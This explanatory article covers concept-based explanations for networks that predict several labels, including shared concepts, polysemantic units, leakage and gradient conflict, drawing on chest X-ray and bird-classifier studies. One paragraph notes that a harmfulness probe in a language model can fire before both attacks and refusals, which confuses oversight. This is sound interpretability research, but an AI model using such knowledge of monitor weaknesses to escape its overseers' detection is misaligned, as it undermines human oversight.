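# Ambiguous explanations when one learned concept serves several output labels

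## Labels, tasks and learned concepts

A concept is a pattern that a neural network has learned to detect in its input, such as a hooked beak in a photograph of a bird or an enlarged heart on an X-ray. A concept-based explanation explains a prediction by naming the concepts that the network detected. Many networks make several predictions from one input, and they usually base them all on a shared set of concepts. An explanation can therefore name the right concept without showing which prediction it supported.

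Suppose a model reports two findings on one chest X-ray: consolidation, in which dense material fills part of the lung, and atelectasis, in which part of the lung has collapsed. For both findings, the explanation highlights the same patch at the base of the left lung. This overlap may be justified. Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026) point out in *C²A* that a collapsed lobe looks much like a neighbouring opacity, and Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) note in *MedicalPatchNet* that one image region can legitimately support several diagnoses. But the highlighted patch alone does not show whether the model used one pattern for both findings or found two patterns in the same place. It also does not show which of the two findings would disappear if the pattern were gone.

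### One label, many labels, several tasks

A label is one of the outputs a model predicts. In single-label prediction, exactly one label is true of each input, so a scene can be labelled a ski resort or an airfield but not both. In multi-label prediction, several labels can be true at once, as with most hospital X-rays. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced a large collection of chest X-rays with fourteen such labels, which many of the studies below use. In multitask prediction, one network solves different kinds of problem, such as estimating both the distance to each point in a street photograph and the type of object there.

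In all these cases, the model usually has shared lower layers and a separate head for each label or task. The shared layers turn the input into a set of numbers, and each head computes its output from them. Gogineni and colleagues build on DenseNet-121, a common image network whose shared layers produce 1,024 measurements at each of 49 positions in the X-ray. A standard classifier averages each measurement over the positions and gives every head the same 1,024 averages. Each head may be just a list of weights, so any difference in how the model treats consolidation and atelectasis has to lie in those weights.

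A head produces a raw score, and a further function turns scores into probabilities. Single-label networks generally use the softmax function, which divides each label's exponentiated score by the sum over all labels:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so the labels compete. Multi-label networks generally pass each score through its own sigmoid:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s_k}}$$

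If two labels both have a score of 2, softmax gives each a probability of 0.5, while the sigmoid gives each 0.88. If the second label's score rises to 4, the first label's probability stays at 0.88 under the sigmoid but falls to 0.12 under softmax, even though the evidence for the first label has not changed.

This kind of competition is poorly suited to X-rays. Wienholt and colleagues trained PIP-Net, an interpretable image classifier, on CheXpert using its published code and default settings, and it gave meaningful predictions for only two of the fourteen labels. They suspect this was partly because the training procedure favours a single winning label per image. They also list other possible causes, such as the rarity of some findings, but did not test them separately.

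Labels can be correlated even when a model predicts each one with its own sigmoid. In the CheXpert training data, Gogineni and colleagues, who treat uncertain labels as positive, count atelectasis in 64% of the studies that show consolidation, and consolidation in 41% of those that show atelectasis. A pattern that helps predict one of these findings will therefore often help predict the other, even if it is a sign of only one.

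### Activations, weights and contributions

The simplest head adds up evidence. Write $a_i$ for the activation of concept $i$, meaning how strongly the network detects it in this input, and $w_{ki}$ for the weight that connects concept $i$ to label $k$. The score of label $k$ is then

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{ki}\,a_i$$

where the bias $b_k$ is a constant that sets the score when no concept is active. Each term $w_{ki}a_i$ is the contribution of concept $i$ to label $k$. The activation is the same for every label, and the weight is not. Most concept explanations are ranked lists of these terms, cut off after the first few.

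This example uses invented numbers to show how much the cut can hide. The model detects a hazy opacity and, more weakly, a shifted fissure (the boundary between two lobes, which moves when a lobe loses volume).

| | Activation | Consolidation | Atelectasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazy opacity | 2 | 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Shifted fissure | 1 | 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 |
| Bias | | −0.5 | −0.3 |
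| Score | | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Probability (sigmoid) | | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The opacity ranks first in both lists, so an explanation that shows only the top concept would be identical for the two diagnoses. But removing the opacity lowers the probability of consolidation to 0.31 and that of atelectasis only to 0.60, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the model would no longer report consolidation but would still report atelectasis. The fissure, which does the most to distinguish the two labels, is not listed.

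The meaning of a contribution also depends on the output function. With a sigmoid, a contribution of 1.8 raises the log-odds of its own label by 1.8, regardless of the other labels. With softmax, only the differences between scores matter, so a concept can contribute a lot to the highest-scoring label but have little effect on why it ranks above the others. If softmax were applied to the same two labels, the opacity would favour consolidation over atelectasis by only 0.2, and the fissure would favour atelectasis by 1.0.

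Some published explanations leave out the weights. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) compares two concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then derive diagnoses from those concepts alone. The older model, XpertXAI, reports the two concepts with the highest predicted probability. That ranking does not depend on the diagnosis, so every diagnosis on a given X-ray gets the same explanation. The paper's own model, XpertCausal, ranks concepts by how strongly each one supports the diagnosis. For suspected cancer on an X-ray with a mass near the root of the lung, XpertXAI gave "mass" and "opacities", whereas XpertCausal gave "mass" and an irregular hilum (the lung root), which matched the radiologist's report.

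The same arithmetic can be applied to image patches or to recurring visual patterns. Wienholt and colleagues cut each X-ray into 64 patches, compute a score for every label from each patch alone, and average the scores before applying the sigmoid, so their map gives the exact contribution of each patch. It does not identify which visual concept within a patch produced the score. They acknowledge this limit, which leaves the opening example unresolved. Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LanIC*, extracted about 5,000 recurring patterns from a chest X-ray classifier and fitted a new linear head that sums over 20 to 50 of them for each diagnosis. So far the patterns have example images but no names.

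The sums are exact only where the last step is a weighted sum. Later layers may combine a concept from an earlier layer with other concepts in ways that no single weight can describe, so its contribution is an estimate.

### What a concept is inside a network

The obvious place to look for a concept is a unit, a single neuron or channel with one activation value per input or image position. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Although the network was trained without object labels, its unit 150 learned to respond to airplanes. A threshold on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a different set of photographs.

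Some units are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. One such unit might fire for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of methods for interpreting networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn that interpretations of polysemantic units are more likely to be wrong or incomplete. An airplane detector that helps to recognise both airfields and hangars is not polysemantic, because it has one meaning even though it serves two labels.

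Many researchers look for features, which are directions in a layer's activation space. With two units, "both rise" is one direction and "the first rises while the second falls" is another, and either could represent a concept that neither unit represents alone. A layer can also represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these features. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

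$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $z_j$ its strength. Training penalises both the error of the reconstruction and the total of the strengths, which pushes most $z_j$ to zero. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, applied one to a chest X-ray model and expanded its 512 activations into a dictionary sixteen times as large. An automatic naming procedure produced 21 distinct descriptions that picked out the right images more than 70% of the time, against two for the original units. Several of the names join two diagnoses, such as "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" (fluid in the lungs with an enlarged heart).

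Renzulli and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's correlations spread over the labels. A feature tied to one label would score 0, and one spread evenly over fourteen labels would score 3.8. The average fell from 2.38 for the original units to 2.25 for the dictionary, a small improvement.

A concept can take the form of a prototype, a learned reference pattern displayed as patches from training images. The prototype's similarity to part of a new image is the activation in the formula above. A bird classifier might match a beak in the photograph to a stored beak and add the weighted similarity to the score for a species. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) review these models in *This looks like what?* and observe that a match does not specify whether colour, shape or texture produced it. In some of these models, several labels share one pool of prototypes.

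To find out whether a network encodes a concept chosen in advance, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the network's activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant. If a probe could predict an applicant's gender from the activations of a model that screens résumés, that would show that the model encodes gender, but not that gender affects the ranking. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguishes the information a representation contains from the information the model relies on for its output.

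Showing that a network relies on a unit, feature or subspace requires an intervention such as ablation, which means removing that part and measuring how the output changes. Bau and colleagues tested how well their network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing scores 50%. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 64.0% when they silenced the four units that detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, out of 512 in the last convolutional layer. Silencing the twenty most important units lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 scene labels only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. An average over so many labels can hide large drops in accuracy on a few of them. Räuker and colleagues add that the effect of disturbing a unit varies with the context and with which other units are disturbed simultaneously.

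In the same experiments, the units that best matched a nameable concept were those that mattered to many scene classes, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. So, at least in that network, the concepts that are easiest to put into an explanation are also the ones whose names help least in identifying a label.

Steering, the opposite of ablation, adds or strengthens a feature during a run to change the model's behaviour. Bau and colleagues switched on twenty "door" units in a network that generates pictures of churches, and doors appeared on the buildings. When they switched on the same units at a spot in the sky, no door appeared. A feature's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, so one successful trial does not establish what the feature will do elsewhere.

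### Why the ambiguity matters

A doctor checking a diagnosis needs evidence for that diagnosis rather than for illness in general. In the table of associations a radiologist made for Rafferty and colleagues, "opacities" count towards suspected cancer, pneumonia and cardiac failure, which need very different treatment, and "pleural disease" counts towards five conditions. Heatmaps can also be unspecific. In *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023) found that existing methods tend to highlight similar regions for every label, sometimes even for a finding that is absent. They used sets of four images in which only one contained the finding, and measured the share of the highlighting that fell on that image. An even spread would give 0.25. On CheXpert, the popular method Grad-CAM scored 0.14, while their own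 model, which builds a separate map for each label, scored 0.49.

An engineer who fixes a fault in one label's output can damage another output that relies on the same concept. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray on which a model falsely detected a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and every explanation method they tried highlighted a chest tube. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a tube predicts the label without being a sign of the disease. But CheXpert also has a label for support devices, for which the tube is the right evidence. Ablating a "tube" feature would fix the pneumothorax output but harm the support devices output, so the engineer has to remove the tube's influence on the pneumothorax output only.

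A dangerous behaviour and the safeguard against it can depend on the same concept, which makes oversight difficult. Fel and colleagues point out that a language model must recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it for that reason. A probe for harmfulness may therefore respond both when the model is about to help with an attack and when it is about to decline. If an overseer treats the signal as a sign of bad intent, refusals will cause false alarms. Removing the concept to make the model safer may also remove its ability to refuse.

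## How one concept can serve several labels

One internal concept can affect several outputs. For example, a chest tube is sound evidence for one label and a source of error for another, and a harmfulness signal can come before an attack or a refusal. This can happen in at least four ways, which need different tests and repairs. The medical examples in the table use pneumonia (a lung infection) and effusion (a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall).

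| Case | What happens | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concept | One meaning is evidence for several labels | An opacity raises the scores of both pneumonia and effusion | The strongest examples all show the same thing, and removing the concept changes several scores |
| Polysemantic unit | One unit responds to several unrelated things | A unit fires for dogs, violins and oceans | The strongest examples fall into unrelated groups that activate the unit by different routes |
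| Leakage | A named concept's activation carries information beyond the concept | "Tumour grade" also encodes whether the cancer has spread | The activation predicts a label or another concept better than the true concept does |
| Context-dependent role | One meaning changes how the network uses other evidence | "Patient lying down" changes what a haze over the lung indicates | Removing the concept has different effects on the same label in different inputs |

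These cases can overlap. A polysemantic unit may also leak, and a shared concept may matter to one label only in certain contexts.

### Testing for meaning and for use

An airplane detector would pass both parts of the test for a shared concept because its strongest examples all show airplanes and removing it lowers the scores of both airfields and hangars. Showing that a unit is polysemantic is harder because many naming methods give each unit only its best-matching concept. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) points out that such methods are not designed for units that match several concepts well.

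*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) looks for the routes by which a unit becomes active. The method collects the image regions that activate the unit most and calculates how much each unit in the layer below contributed in each region. A clustering algorithm then groups the regions by these contributions and determines the number of groups. If dogs, violins and oceans activate the unit through different units below, three groups should appear. The method then replaces the unit with one subunit per group. The subunits' activations always add up to the original activation, so the network's predictions stay the same.

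Some apparent polysemanticity comes from the way researchers display a unit. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) describes a Florida jay prototype shown as a single low-contrast patch. From that patch alone, a viewer cannot tell whether the prototype represents the belly or the feet. More patches show that it represents the white belly near the blue feathers.

In language, a neuron that fires on "bank" both in sentences about rivers and in sentences about money may look polysemantic when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) takes the difference between a neuron's average activations for the two senses and divides it by their pooled standard deviation. A result above 2 means the neuron distinguishes the senses, and a result below 0.5 means an active neuron treats them alike.

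A context-dependent role would escape all these tests, because the concept's meaning never changes. When a patient stands, fluid in the chest sinks to the bottom. When the patient lies flat, it spreads out behind the lung and can cast a haze over one whole side of the X-ray. A network could therefore use "lying down" to decide how much a haze counts towards effusion:

$$s_{\text{effusion}} = b + w\,a_{\text{haze}} + w'\,a_{\text{haze}}\,a_{\text{lying}}$$

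Removing "lying down" lowers the effusion score when there is a haze and changes nothing when there isn't. No single weight from "lying down" to effusion can describe both results, so a researcher has to repeat the ablation on different kinds of input. Some features of language models can work similarly. For example, a feature that represents "the opposite of" would favour "small" after "big" and "cold" after "hot".

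### Why this label, and why not the other one?

The hazy opacity ranked first for two diagnoses but did little to distinguish between them. A second invented example shows when that matters. A network has two units, $u$ and $v$, and both biases are zero.

| | Activation | Pneumonia | Effusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit $u$ | 2.0 | 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0 | 2.0 × 1.4 = 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Unit $v$ | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 | 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 | 1.2 |
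| Score | | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Unit $u$ tops both explanations. It is the right answer to "why pneumonia?" because it supplies 3.0 of the 3.9 points. It is a poor answer to "why pneumonia rather than effusion?" because it supplies only 0.2 of the 1.4 points that separate the labels. Unit $v$ supplies the other 1.2. In general, concept $i$ favours label $P$ over label $Q$ by

$$a_i\,(w_{Pi}-w_{Qi})$$

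so a large contribution to both labels mostly cancels. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applies the same idea to a whole layer. With a linear head, the choice between two labels depends only on those two labels' weights, and an explanation of that choice can ignore everything else in the layer.

Removing each unit in turn gives these probabilities:

| | Pneumonia (softmax) | Pneumonia (sigmoid) | Effusion (sigmoid) |
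|---|---|---|---|
| Both units | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Without $u$ | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Without $v$ | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With softmax over these two labels, removing $u$ has little effect, while removing $v$ leaves the labels with nearly equal probabilities. With independent sigmoids, removing $v$ has little effect, while removing $u$ lowers the predicted probability of effusion below a cut-off of 0.5.

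The question "why pneumonia rather than effusion?" suits a model that can report only one label. A model with independent sigmoids can report both, as it does here. The natural alternative to pneumonia is then "no pneumonia", so the relevant figure is the concept's full contribution of 3.0. If such a model reports pneumonia but not effusion, an explanation has to cover both what raised the pneumonia score above its cut-off and what kept the effusion score below its own. The difference between the scores shows which label ranks higher, but it explains neither result.

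A small increase in concept $i$ changes the logarithm of label $k$'s probability at the rate

$$\text{softmax: } w_{ki}-\sum_j p_j w_{ji} \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid: } (1-p_k)\,w_{ki}$$

Only the softmax expression subtracts the average weight over all labels, so it compares each label with the others. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes the related point that tracing a softmax probability back to the input compares labels, whereas tracing the raw score back does not.

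The cancellation also occurs in trained networks. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) extracted ten concepts from an image classifier's activations on beagles, then measured how each affected the gap between the scores for "beagle" and "English foxhound", a breed the model often confuses with the beagle. One concept was important for recognising beagles but did little to separate the two breeds. Another mattered much more for choosing between the breeds than for recognising beagles, and it favoured the foxhound. Several of the most important concepts raised both scores, as general evidence for a hound would. When the alternative was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the model confuses with the beagle less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

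Visser and colleagues repeated the removals on 202 pairs of classes. Removing the two concepts their method ranked highest shifted the gap more than removing two random ones. Their method's advantage over an ordinary importance ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the alternative class. They advise caution about the exact scores because the ten concepts only approximate the network's activations.

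### "Sun or dog"

A single label can also lead a network to merge two meanings. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues illustrate this with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if the picture contains the sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. Earlier prototype networks train images of the same class to match the same prototypes, so they could learn one prototype that responds to both the sun and the dog, where a person would expect two. This is more likely if the training favours a small number of prototypes.

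The merged prototype does not reduce accuracy when "happy" is the only label. If a label for good weather is added, only the sun is evidence for it, but the prototype activates equally for the sun and the dog. A head that uses only this prototype must therefore give both the same score for good weather.

Nauta and colleagues try to prevent such merging by training the prototypes before introducing any labels. They make two altered versions of each image, with changes that a person would consider unimportant, and train the network to assign matching patches in the two versions to the same prototype. They then add the labels and train the whole network. To test this on bird photographs, they took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and measured how often these showed the same body part. The average was 0.93 for the best version of their method, PIP-Net, and between 0.14 and 0.46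 for four earlier methods.

Part of that gap comes from a newer image network. PIP-Net scored 0.65 with the same type of network as the earlier methods. The best version scored only 0.60 before it was trained on the labels, so the labels had some benefit.

### Leakage

Leakage is easiest to define in a concept bottleneck model, where every concept has a name and a true value. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the activation that the model computes for it, and $Y$ the label. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures, in bits, how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the two standard definitions as

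$$\text{task leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

$$\text{inter-concept leakage: } I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j), \quad j \neq i$$

True concepts also predict labels and one another, so only predictive power beyond theirs counts as leakage. If bald men in a collection of photographs often have beards, an accurate "bald" activation will predict beards to some extent without any leakage.

A toy problem from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, shows how a concept can leak and still be accurate. The label is true whenever at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose that each concept is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other, and that a model computes these activations for concept 1:

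| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Activation of concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | False | 0.1 |
| Absent | Present | True | 0.4 |
| Present | Absent or present | True | 0.9 |

In this invented example, the model is always right about concept 1 with a cut-off of 0.5, but the difference between activations of 0.1 and 0.4 reveals concept 2. The true value of concept 1 provides 0.31 bits of information about the label, while the activation provides all 0.81 bits needed to determine it. The activation also provides 0.5 bits about concept 2, although the two concepts are unrelated. When Parisini and colleagues trained a real model that put little weight on getting the concepts right, its activation for concept 1 strongly predicted both the label and concept 2.

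Leakage can mislead someone who tries to correct the model. Parisini and colleagues describe a system that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the activation for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade also changes this hidden information, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

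Ordinary accuracy scores can miss this. On a synthetic image task, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model was unaffected, but the other scored 67 percentage points below a head trained on the true concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also developed a score for each type of leakage and tested how well it tracked this loss of accuracy in eight settings: three synthetic datasets in two versions each, bird photographs and skin lesions. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.84 for task leakage and between 0.41 and 0.86 for inter-concept leakage, and the two were comparable in four of the eight settings. Comparable correlations do not show that the two types leaked equal amounts of information. The researchers consider task leakage the main problem overall.

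Their experiments point to four causes:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Training rewards correct labels much more than correct concepts.
- **Too much room in the activation.** A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a continuous number or a vector can hold far more.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing a large share of the concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A head that is too simple.** Leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label depended on combinations of concepts but the head could only add them up.

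The last cause connects leakage with context-dependent roles. A head that can only add cannot represent "a haze counts for more if the patient is lying down". During training, the lower layers can make up for this by encoding the patient's position in the activation for haze.

Expert annotations do not rule out leakage. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested a standard bottleneck model that predicts the gender of celebrities from attributes such as hair colour. They measured leakage by comparing how well a classifier could predict gender from the true attribute values and from the model's activations, starting with the attributes least related to gender. Leakage was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and "big lips" and "bald" appeared to add the most. The same type of model scored 0.10 on bird photographs.

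In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (November 2026) removed the meaning of the concepts by shuffling their labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might carry the labels of a picture of a fish, and retrained each model. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Models that pass only yes-or-no concepts to the head scored 1.0%. A label-free bottleneck model, which takes its concept scores from an image-and-text model instead of human annotators, scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels. Its head was predicting the class from the pattern of 892 continuous activations, regardless of what the concepts were called.

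The test is somewhat artificial for the label-free model, because Park had to switch off a quality check that would have rejected all the shuffled concepts. But the normally trained version had the same weakness. On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% when Park set 50 of its 143 concepts to their correct values.

### Is some leakage useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a list leaves out scales, a model cannot identify reptiles reliably unless it gets the missing information some other way, so banning leakage means accepting poor predictions.

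The main experiment uses CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 annotated attributes, but gives the models only 22 of the attributes. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.3% and recognised the 22 attributes almost as well. Correcting the attributes also improved the hybrid's predictions. On average, 4.3 of its five most important inputs for each species matched those of the leak-free model, about as many as matched between two leak-free models with different random starting points (4.5).

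These results required an additional penalty that trains the model to predict the label correctly after all its named concepts are set to their true values. Without the penalty, the average overlap was only 2.0, and corrections no longer helped. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends only "benign" leakage. The additional information must cover what the list lacks, and the model's information about a named concept must be in a part of the activation that a user can change without affecting the rest.

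The hybrid is a favourable case because it stores its additional information in separate, unnamed activations. If leakage means only information hidden inside a named concept, much of this would not count as leakage. The experiment supports storing the missing information separately, but it is weaker evidence that "tumour grade" can safely carry information about the spread of a cancer. In the same study, some models that store each concept as a vector did respond well to corrections, so storing extra information within a named concept does not always fail.

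The explanation remains incomplete in any case. The hybrid classifies about 26 percentage points more of the birds correctly than the leak-free model, and its 22 named attributes cannot account for that gain. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a leak-free model with the same list explains no more and predicts worse. Parisini and colleagues take the stricter view that a task is not suited to a concept-based model if the list is incomplete and nobody can extend it. Their rule is safer for an overseer who needs to know everything that a prediction depended on. The hybrid is better for a user who mainly wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them.

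### Broad concepts and narrow ones

Suppose a bird classifier uses "yellow feathers" as evidence for nine species. The concept has one clear meaning, so it is not polysemantic. It is also very informative: if 200 species are equally common and the concept is present in exactly nine of them, it reduces the uncertainty from 7.6 bits to 3.2. It explains well why the classifier chose one of these nine species rather than a crow. But if its weights to the nine are equal, the explanation is ambiguous because it doesn't show why the classifier chose that species over the other eight.

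Park found a similar group in a trained model. One learned profile, roughly "black all over", covered blackbirds, a grackle, a cowbird, a crow and an ani, which belong to three different families. The annotated attributes hardly distinguish these birds, and Park notes that one more attribute that does is especially informative in such a group. Explanations often include narrower concepts that help tell the birds apart, alongside the broad one. For one bird, an explanation reproduced in *VLG-CBM* (2024) lists a contribution of 0.80 for "yellow or orange plumage" and 1.96 for "a yellow head". The contributions of the unlisted concepts add up to 5.53.

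Whether a concept counts as shared also depends on how finely people divide the labels. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes a prototype that groups small yellow warblers, vireos and flycatchers. The study labels all of these birds "landbird", so the prototype serves one label. If the labels were species, the same prototype would serve many of them.

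It is harder to say when a broad concept is really several narrow ones. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions are exactly those that fit all the objects. Adding a description narrows the concept, so "yellow" covers more birds than "yellow" and "on the belly" together. By this definition "yellow" is a concept, but the set of all suns and dogs is not if the only available descriptions are "sun" and "dog", because neither fits every member. Adding a description that fits them all, such as "makes the children happy", would make the set a concept.

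The verdict on a concept therefore depends on the vocabulary used to test it. Nauta and colleagues found prototypes such as "anything bright blue", which score badly on a test based on body parts even though a person understands them immediately. A network may also use categories that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts these as concepts too, and describes the meanings of a polysemantic neuron as unrelated only "from a human perspective".

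The clustering method of Bağcı and colleagues needs no vocabulary, but it could split concepts too finely. If yellow bellies and yellow wings activate a "yellow" unit through different units below it, the method may separate them, even though "yellow" describes both well.

A practical rule is to split a concept when its narrower versions should have different weights. If a yellow belly is evidence for one species and a yellow wing for another, a single "yellow" unit can't distinguish the two cases, whatever its weights. If the two always count equally, splitting them makes the explanation more detailed but leaves every prediction unchanged. Adding a label can change whether a split is needed. "Yellow feathers" is enough to tell a goldfinch from a crow, but a model that must also tell goldfinches from yellow warblers needs concepts that specify where the yellow is.

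## Why joint training makes units serve several labels

Training changes a network's weights in small steps that lower the total error over all labels. No one specifies which concepts the labels should share or keep separate, so whether two labels end up using the same unit depends on how those steps combine.

### How two labels push on one activation

Multi-label networks with sigmoid heads usually minimise the binary cross-entropy loss. With $y_k = 1$ when label $k$ is true and $0$ when it is false,

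$$L = -\sum_k \big[\,y_k \log p_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big]$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the score $s_k$ is simply $p_k - y_k$, the predicted probability minus the true label. The score contains the term $w_{ki}a_i$, so a small increase in activation $a_i$ raises $s_k$ by $w_{ki}$ times as much. Adding up over the labels gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,w_{ki}$$

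Training moves against the gradient, so each label pushes the activation by $(y_k - p_k)\,w_{ki}$. The push is large when the model is badly wrong about the label and the weight between the unit and that label is large.

In the first worked example, hazy opacity has weights of 0.9 to consolidation and 0.8 to atelectasis. Suppose the model currently gives each finding a probability of 0.6.

| Findings present | Push from consolidation | Push from atelectasis | Total |
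|---|---|---|---|
| Both | +0.36 | +0.32 | +0.68 |
| Consolidation only | +0.36 | −0.48 | −0.12 |
| Atelectasis only | −0.54 | +0.32 | −0.22 |
| Neither | −0.54 | −0.48 | −1.02 |

When the findings are both present or both absent, the pushes add up, and the opacity detector gets about twice the training signal it would get from one label. When only one finding is present, the pushes mostly cancel. The more often the findings occur together, the more of the training signal comes from the cases in the first and last rows.

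Two labels that exclude each other can still push a shared unit in the same direction. If the weight to atelectasis were −0.8, an X-ray showing only consolidation would produce pushes of +0.36 and +0.48. One unit can therefore serve both labels, as evidence for one and against the other.

Training also changes the weights in the head. The weight from unit $i$ to label $k$ changes in proportion to $(y_k - p_k)\,a_i$, so a label gains weight on any unit that tends to be active when the label is true, whatever the unit means. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 in every study with consolidation and 0 in all others. Its weight to atelectasis stops changing only when the model's average probability of atelectasis in those studies matches the true share, which was 64% in the CheXpert counts by Gogineni and colleagues. If atelectasis is rarer elsewhere and no other unit carries the same information,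 the weight ends up positive. From then on, errors in predicting atelectasis also change the unit, which can gradually become a sign of both findings.

### Gradient conflict

The shared layers contain many weights, so label $k$ has a long list of derivatives with respect to them, its gradient $g_k$. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_k$ changes the loss of another label $l$ by about $-\eta\, g_k \cdot g_l$. Two gradients conflict when this inner product is negative:

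$$g_k \cdot g_l < 0$$

A step that improves one label then makes the other worse. The same definition applies to whole tasks.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) uses this criterion, in the form of a negative cosine similarity, and removes the part of each conflicting gradient that opposes the other. This can reduce interference, but it does not change agreeing gradients, which add up and favour shared units.

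A shortage of units can produce conflict even between unrelated tasks. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two tasks with four-bit inputs. The first task was either to report the first bit or to say whether the first two bits differed. The second task was either to report the third bit or to say whether the third and fourth bits differed. They trained a separate network for each of the four pairings, with 1 to 20 hidden units and 100 random starts per width. Conflict was strongest with three hidden units, where the average cosine was −0.81. Networks of that size reached only 88% and 86% accuracy when both tasks required comparing two bits. With seven or more units, every run solved every task.

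But the average cosine was also negative in the wide networks, so conflict does not prove that a network has too few units. Counting how often conflict occurs can also mislead. When Wu and colleagues adapted the language model BERT to pairs of tasks, the share of training steps with conflict tended to rise for one pair as they added trainable parameters. They suggest this happened because the gradients were approaching a right angle, where even a slightly negative cosine counts as a conflict.

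### Scarce capacity

A layer with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If more than n concepts are useful, the network has to drop some or represent several in overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated this as the division of a fixed budget. If $d_i$ is the direction in which a layer stores feature $i$, including its length, the capacity that the feature receives is

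$$C_i = \frac{(d_i \cdot d_i)^2}{\sum_j (d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes feature $i$ itself, so a feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Overlap with other features lowers a feature's capacity, and the capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

Two features stored in one dimension as $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = -1$ each have a capacity of $1/(1+1) = 1/2$. If the first direction were twice as long as the second, their capacities would be 0.8 and 0.2.

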